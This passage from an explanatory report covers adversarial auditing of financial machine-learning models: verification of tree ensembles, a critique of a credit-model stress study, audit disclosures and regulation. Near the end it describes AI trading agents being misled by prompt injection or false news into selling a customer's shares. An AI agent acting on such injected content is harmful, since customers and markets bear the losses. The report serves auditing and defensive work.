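An auditor with access to a model's decision trees can sometimes use formal verification to prove that no attack exists within a certain distance of a record. This works because each leaf corresponds to a box, defined by the range of values in every field that leads to that leaf. The verifier looks for sets of overlapping boxes, one from each tree, and adds up their scores.

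For example, a model with two very small trees could score the applicant who earns 50,000 and uses 40% of her card limit. One tree adds 1 point if her income is above 52,000 and otherwise subtracts 1. The other adds 1 point if she uses 35% of her limit or less and otherwise subtracts 2. The lender approves her if the total is above zero.

| Income | Share of limit used | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
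| 52,000 or less | Above 35% | −3 | Refuse |
| Above 52,000 | Above 35% | −1 | Refuse |
| 52,000 or less | 35% or less | 0 | Refuse |
| Above 52,000 | 35% or less | 2 | Approve |

Only the last combination leads to approval. To reach it, she has to add more than 2,000 to her income and reduce her card use by 5 points. On the scale used earlier, where 1 means an income of 100,000 or a fully used limit, the larger of these changes is 0.05. Because the table contains every case, this proves that no record that differs from hers by less than 0.05 in each field will get the loan.

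A model with hundreds of trees is too large to write out as a table. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, explain that finding the smallest input change that alters the model's output is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their method instead computes a guaranteed lower limit on the size of that change. On a 200-tree model that recognises handwritten digits, it took 12.6 seconds per image, while the exact method took about ten minutes. The lower limits were enough to prove that 78% of the test images would keep their correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

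A successful attack sets an upper limit on the smallest change that works. If a verifier proves that no change below 0.03 works and an attack succeeds at 0.06, the smallest successful change is between the two. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes a program that gives both limits when it can't find the exact answer, and that can produce concrete examples for an auditor to inspect.

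Each proof covers one record and one model. It shows that the decision stays the same, though that decision may have been wrong from the start. It does not cover the code that computes the fields or the checks that follow the model.

The bigger difficulty is choosing which range of changes the proof should cover. Verifiers usually let every field move by the same amount in both directions, but people who cheat don't have to stay within those limits. A proof for changes of up to 10% would not have covered the loan officer who more than halved a customer's debts. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with four data points. Its model is right about three of the four even if an attacker can move each point anywhere within a square. But if one field is easier to raise than to lower and the other is hard to change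 in either direction, the realistic region is a rectangle, and the model is right about only two.

The region can also include records that nobody could submit, such as a loan whose instalment doesn't match its amount. A proof for the whole region still covers the valid records. But if the verifier finds a counterexample, the auditor has to check whether anyone could submit it.

Auditors can choose a better region by rating how much it costs an attacker to raise and to lower each field. Chen, Wang and their colleagues did this for a model that detects spam links on Twitter, and trained it to resist changes within the resulting region. Evading their best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading one trained in the ordinary way. The ratings are still a judgement about attackers, so a proof based on them is less reliable if that judgement is wrong.

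### Does an economic crisis make attacks easier?

A proof or a clean test also reflects conditions at a particular time. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that attacks on a credit model did nearly twice as much damage in unsettled periods as in calm ones.

The study divides Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move. It treats periods with a VIX below 15 as calm and above 20 as stress, and trains a separate LightGBM model on each group. The attack used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on 2,000 test loans per group and could change each field by up to 0.1.

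| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| AUC without an attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy under attack | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |
| Rise in share of defaults missed, flagging the riskiest 50% | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Rise in share of defaults missed, flagging the riskiest 10% | 4.3 points | 4.1 points |

The headline figure of 1.97 is the fall in AUC under stress divided by the fall in calm periods (0.0877/0.0446). Accuracy and expected loss were slightly worse in the calm period. The near-tripling in missed defaults in the fifth row is about 15 extra loans instead of 5.

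An AUC of 1.0000 means that the model ranked every defaulter as riskier than every borrower who repaid. No real credit model does this. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* reports about 0.90 on Lending Club loans, which is already suspiciously high, and Baviskar's companion paper, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), reports 0.735 on another credit dataset. Baviskar attributes the perfect score to how easily the chosen fields separate the two groups. A more likely explanation is that some field records what happened after the loan began, such as the amount repaid. If so, the attack changes information that no lender has when deciding on an application.

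The attack itself is doubtful too. Tree models have no useful gradient, so the study estimates one by moving each field by 0.0001 and checking whether the score changes. For most fields it won't, so the attack can probably alter only the fields whose values lie right beside a threshold. The attack also pushed predicted risk both up and down. Expected loss, which is calculated from predicted risk, rose because the model predicted many more defaults, whereas a dishonest borrower would want a lower predicted risk.

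The comparison doesn't isolate economic stress. The calm model had 166,027 loans and the stress model 100,976, so the smaller dataset may explain some of the difference. The United States had no recession in 2014 or 2015, and a volatile month on the stock market isn't a credit crisis. The threshold figures are also odd. With a default rate of 17.4%, flagging the riskiest 10% of loans should catch at most 57% of defaults, but the study reports that only 2.9% were missed before the attack. Perhaps many loans shared the same score.

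Still, Baviskar reasonably suggests that more applicants may score close to the cutoff in bad times, so that small changes flip more decisions. A lender could test this better by attacking its current model with applications from both good and bad years, because lenders enter a real crisis with a model trained on the calmer years before it.

### Retraining, drift and suppliers

Audits go out of date in calm times as well. If a bank audits its fraud model once a year and retrains it every month, it uses the audited version for one month in twelve. Retraining may remove a weakness that the audit found or create a new one.

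The rule of three also assumes that future applications resemble the sample, which stops being true if the lender starts advertising to students. Attackers change their methods too. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists detecting changes in attackers' behaviour and readjusting defences after a model update as open problems. Firms often learn late whether an attack succeeded, and a defence that keeps adapting may introduce new weaknesses. The survey recommends evaluating systems continuously against adaptive attackers instead of on a fixed set of tests.

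Purchased components make it harder to know whether a bank is still running the system that was audited. A bank may buy its identity check, its device score and part of its fraud model from suppliers who update them without asking. Suppose a system has four such components, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing in any month. The chance that none has changed after six months is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. A contract requiring suppliers to announce each new version would at least let the bank know when to test again.

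A full audit after every update would cost too much, but a bank can keep the records from earlier attacks and run them through each new version. This quickly shows whether an old weakness has returned, but not whether there is a new one. For tree models, the routine can also include proofs. *CERBO* (2026) describes a program that certifies which changes would get a refused applicant approved. It is meant to help honest applicants, but it works on any tree ensemble already in use, and the paper suggests running it again whenever the applicant population changes.

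### What the auditors could reach

The auditors' access limits all five kinds of coverage. With documents alone, they can check whether the design includes sensible controls, but not whether the controls exist. Of the seven trading agents whose code Wang and Saxena checked, one lacked the risk agent its paper described. With a test copy that returns scores, auditors can run black-box attacks with as many tries as they like, but they need the trees themselves for formal verification. They need the whole process, or a faithful copy of it, to find out whether a wrong decision would get past the later checks.

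A black-box audit also depends on the firm's honesty. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) explains that a firm that can recognise test queries can distort the result.

### What an audit statement should disclose

"The model passed an adversarial audit" could describe ten random changes or six months of work by specialists. A useful statement gives enough detail for a reader to see which of the five kinds of coverage were thin. This is how one might look for an invented lender:

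| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the credit model and its cutoff, but not the identity check |
| Access | A copy of the trees and the code that computes the fields, but not the training data |
| Attacker | An applicant who can change income, debts, loan purpose, amount and term |
| Validity rules | The search recomputed the instalment after every change |
| Attacks | A genetic search, then two weeks' work on an adaptive attack |
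| Tries | Up to 1,000 scores per application |
| Sample | 3,000 refused applications, drawn at random from last year's |
| Result | No valid approvals, so these attacks probably succeed on less than 0.1% of similar applications |
| Check on the attacks | The same attacks succeeded on 9% of applications against version 4.1 |
| Not tested | False documents, brokers who see many decisions, applications since the last rise in interest rates |
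| Expires | When the lender retrains the model or moves the cutoff, or a supplier changes a component |

The statement should include the validity rules because the way FraudBench handled invalid records was enough to reverse its ranking of models. Checking that the attacks work matters even more when an audit finds nothing, since a search that has never succeeded on any model may itself be faulty. CoEvA2's later failure is informative because it had succeeded against the original overdraft forest.

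The statement should also say who chose the scope, who paid for the work and whether the firm refused any request for access. If a lender doesn't want to publish the list of fields that applicants can change, it can publish how many there are and how many it verifies, and give the names only to people who need them to judge the result.

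## What financial and AI rules require

Few rules would require a lender to publish such a statement. Of the six rules compared below, only the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and it covers consumer credit models but few fraud or trading models.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to uses it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or puts its name on it, so a bank that builds its own credit model is a provider.

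The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The duty lasts for the system's whole life, but Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test. The provider chooses the attack, the number of tries, the success rate it will accept and how often to repeat the test. It must declare the model's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't have to declare its accuracy under attack. The five Lending Club networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested would therefore have had nearly the same declared accuracy, although they performed very differently under attack.

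It is also unclear which attackers the rule covers. A loan applicant is a third party, but the lender has authorised her to fill in the form, and typing a false income doesn't obviously exploit a vulnerability in the system. A loan officer who retypes a customer's debts isn't a third party. The clause on designed inputs places no explicit limit on who designs them, so it probably covers both people, but a lender could argue for the narrower reading.

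The EU AI Act lets providers of credit models assess their own systems, so no outside body has to check the lender's work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists the kinds of system for which authorities can designate outside assessors. The list has codes for biometric systems but none for credit scoring.

### Which financial models are high-risk

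Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating a person's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets this entry.

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Score that a credit agency supplies to other firms | Yes |
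| Model that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the interest rate | Yes |
| Model that only sets the interest rate | No |
| Score used only for travel loans or premium credit cards | No |
| Score used only to lend against a customer's shares | No |
| Detector of forged payslips and bank statements | No |
| Tool that helps applicants complete the form | No |

The entry covers people, not companies, so a model that scores only business loans falls outside it. The Commission counts a temporary overdraft as an essential service when it supports a payment. The Luxembourg overdraft model would therefore probably be high-risk if it handled personal accounts.

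The last two rows of the table show gaps that an attacker could use. A lender relies on its forgery detector to catch false incomes that the credit model accepts, but Article 15 applies only to the credit model. According to the Commission's description, the form-filling tool may give "dynamic feedback on how specific answers may influence the likelihood of approval". Such a tool would let a dishonest applicant try different answers and see which ones help, which she normally cannot do. An audit of the credit model that assumed three tries per applicant would be wrong if the lender's website allowed unlimited tries.

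The exception for fraud detection applies if finding fraud is the system's main purpose. It still applies if the lender uses the output in its credit score. A model that blocks stolen cards doesn't assess whether anyone can repay a loan, so it wouldn't meet the definition even without the exception. Systems that look for money laundering also fall outside the definition, unless they are also used as credit models.

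Trading models don't appear in Annex III either. The Commission doesn't treat buying shares or access to margin trading as an essential service, so even a model that decides who may borrow to trade falls outside the high-risk rules if that is all it does.

### Sixteen more months

Article 15 was due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Parliament and the Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that oversee compliance.

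If a private lender puts a credit model into use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the lender significantly changes the model's design after that date. Replacing boosted trees with a neural network would presumably count as a significant change, but retraining the same trees every month on new loans might not, even though retraining can introduce new weaknesses. A lender could therefore use an old design for years without having to test it under Article 15.

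### Break-ins and busy days

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires all but the smallest EU financial firms to test the computer systems behind their critical functions every year. Supervisors also select some firms that must undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least once every three years. Specialists carry out these tests on the firm's live systems, imitating the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack it.

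This is the most realistic attacker in any of the six rules, but the attack is usually a break-in. Testers might show that an intruder can change an income in a lender's database. They would enter a false income in the public form only if the scenario included it.

Trading firms have more specific duties under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, which supplements MiFID II, the EU's law on investment markets. Britain kept its own version, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. Article 5 of that version requires a firm to set out its test methods before it deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. The firm must also assess and validate its systems every year.

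As part of that yearly assessment, the firm runs a stress test with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the past six months. The test increases the volume of messages without changing their content, so a system could pass it and still be misled by a few false orders.

RTS 6 requires firms to run automatic surveillance for market manipulation. This surveillance covers orders that the firm and its clients send, but doesn't test whether someone else's orders can fool the firm's model.

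RTS 6 predates most trading with AI. In February, ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, published a non-binding briefing that partly fills the gap (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 refers to AI explicitly, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their yearly self-assessments. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* highlights the briefing's warning that many small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A model retrained every week changes about fifty times between yearly assessments, and the firm might not regard any of those changes as a substantial update.

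### American, British and Singaporean guidance

SR 11-7 had guided American banks on model risk since 2011. On 17 April 2026, three bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

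The guidance suggests testing a model on data from outside the training sample and from later periods, comparing it with other methods, and examining the quality of its inputs. Validation should generally come before first use, and how often to repeat it depends on the model. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. An adversarial audit would fit well under that heading, but the passages on testing and validation don't mention people who change inputs on purpose.

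One recommended check, outcomes analysis, compares a model's predictions with what later happened. At the European bank with the persistent loan officers, this might have shown that loans near the cutoff defaulted more often than predicted. It wouldn't have shown why, because the bank's main systems kept only the last version of each application.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank must decide for itself how to control them. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the regulators plan to request information on AI models, including these two kinds.

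Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, binds American brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker's controls must stop any order that exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The rule does not cover the reasoning that led to the order. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

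Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement's five principles cover identifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the damage when they perform badly. None deals specifically with manipulated inputs. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions. Unlike the American guidance, they cover generative AI and AI agents.

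| Rule | Credit model | Fraud model | Trading model | Names deliberate input manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for most consumer credit | No, if detecting fraud is its main purpose | No | Yes, with measures "where appropriate" |
| DORA | As part of the firm's computer systems | As part of the firm's computer systems | As part of the firm's computer systems | No, the focus is cyberattack |
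| RTS 6 | No | No | Yes, at investment firms | No, only manipulation by the firm or its clients |
| SR 26-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless generative or agentic | No |
| Rule 15c3-5 | No | No | Its orders only | No |
| SS1/23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### What three firms could leave untested

Suppose a European lender introduces a new consumer credit model in January 2028, so Article 15 applies in full. The lender tests it with a gradient attack that ignores the validity rules, then discards the invalid records and finds almost no successful attacks. In FraudBench, that procedure missed nearly all the feasible attacks on Lending Club loans. The lender could still report the result as evidence of its measures against adversarial examples. A supervisor could object that the test was too weak for the risk, but would need to know what a better test looks like, and the standards that might describe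 one are late.

The same lender could choose not to test for brokers who leave out a customer's debts, staff who retype figures until the score improves, or applicants who practise on the form-filling tool. Each of these gaps could be disputed under Article 15, but the text doesn't clearly forbid any of them. Forged payslips are a simpler case because the detector that should catch them isn't high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it.

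The six rules require even less testing of a bank's fraud model. The bank could comply everywhere it operates without sending the model a single altered payment. It might measure how many past frauds the model catches and hire testers to break into its network every three years. Neither would show whether the model withstands an attacker who learns, which is where the two detectors tested by Lunghi and colleagues differed. The bank could also leave fraud gangs out of its tests. It still has its own reason to look for these weaknesses, because it often has to refund the victims.

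The third firm is an American broker whose customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Suppose an agent reads a false report about a company and sells all 300 of its customer's shares in it. The order passes the controls that rule 15c3-5 requires because the customer owns the shares, the order is an ordinary size and its price is close to the market's. Even if hundreds of agents do the same at once, each order still looks normal. SR 26-2 doesn't apply, because it is for banks and excludes AI agents.

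The broker could therefore skip testing the agent against false news, prompt injection and fake price indicators. The order controls would be more useful against an agent that kept selling shares it didn't have, because the agent should eventually reach a limit. A European investment firm that ran such an agent itself would also need to do the stress test and the yearly self-assessment and have a way to cancel all its orders at once, but it could meet all those duties without testing the agent on false news.

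### Warnings about trading agents

Officials and legislators repeatedly discussed autonomous AI agents in 2026, mostly to warn about them or ask questions. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that these agents could trigger a market meltdown. Wang and Saxena's simulation shows one way this could happen.

On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC chairman 13 questions about agents that trade for private investors. They noted that in their disclosures, brokers deny any duty to "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these agents". A customer who reads such a disclosure learns that the broker hasn't tested the agent, but may wrongly assume that its developer has.

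Three of the questions bear directly on adversarial testing. The legislators asked whether the SEC had required or recommended guardrails such as position limits, order-size limits and approval of trades; whether it had evaluated the risk that agents with similar training would trade alike; and whether it had assessed the danger of agents acting on manipulated information, prompt injection or rumours from social media. They wanted answers by 31 July.

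The last of the 13 questions was whether the SEC has enough legal authority or needs new laws. The legislators also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025. The proposal covered software that favours the broker over the customer, so reviving it wouldn't by itself require anyone to test an agent against false news. Democrats on the same House committee also asked for views on AI in finance more generally, and Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied in August.

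Basic controls seem scarce in banks too. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The figure combines two different controls, and a bank whose only AI model sorts customer emails may not need a kill switch. It still suggests that many banks would struggle to respond to an attack that a test had predicted.

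### Should regulators choose the attack?

RTS 6 prescribes a test in detail, down to the multiple of the previous six months' message volume to use. Regulators could specify tests for manipulated inputs in the same detail, for example by requiring a lender to run a named attack method that respects the validity rules on 3,000 refused applications.

The main argument for a common test is that a firm that chooses its own attack can choose a weak one, sometimes without realising it. A common test would also let supervisors compare lenders. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still check many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions. Zeng and colleagues call for finance-specific benchmarks and stress tests that follow a model through training, use and monitoring. The argument for a common test is strongest for trading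 agents, because a firm doesn't pay for the losses its agents cause other investors in a crash and so has too little reason to test for them.

Firms train for a test they know in advance. Training on FGSM, for example, protected the Lending Club models mainly against FGSM and its close relative PGD. If regulators prescribed FGSM, lenders would probably all train their models to resist it, and supervisors might mistake the good results for proof of safety. Adaptive attacks avoid this problem, but regulators cannot specify one in advance because its design depends on the defence. Fraudsters can also learn from a public test which attacks every lender has prepared for.

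American regulators give a different reason for flexibility, which is that a practice that suits one bank may not work at another that has different risks or uses its model for another purpose. This is true of attacks, since PGD is no use on boosted trees, and a bank that lends through brokers faces different kinds of cheating from one that lends through an app. That is a good reason to let each bank choose a suitable attack, but it doesn't justify letting a bank run none, which SR 26-2 also permits.

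Whether regulators should prescribe a test method or leave it to firms depends largely on whether supervisors can recognise a weak test. If they can, leaving the method to firms is probably better, because the attacks can then change as fast as the models do. Otherwise, a crude compulsory test may catch more than a sophisticated voluntary one that few firms run. A regulator unsure of its expertise could let firms choose the attack but require them to specify the attacker they assumed, state how many tries they allowed, and show that the attack succeeds against an earlier or deliberately weakened version of the model. The lender that threw away its invalid records would have had trouble with the last requirement, because its method would have found almost nothing even on a weak model.
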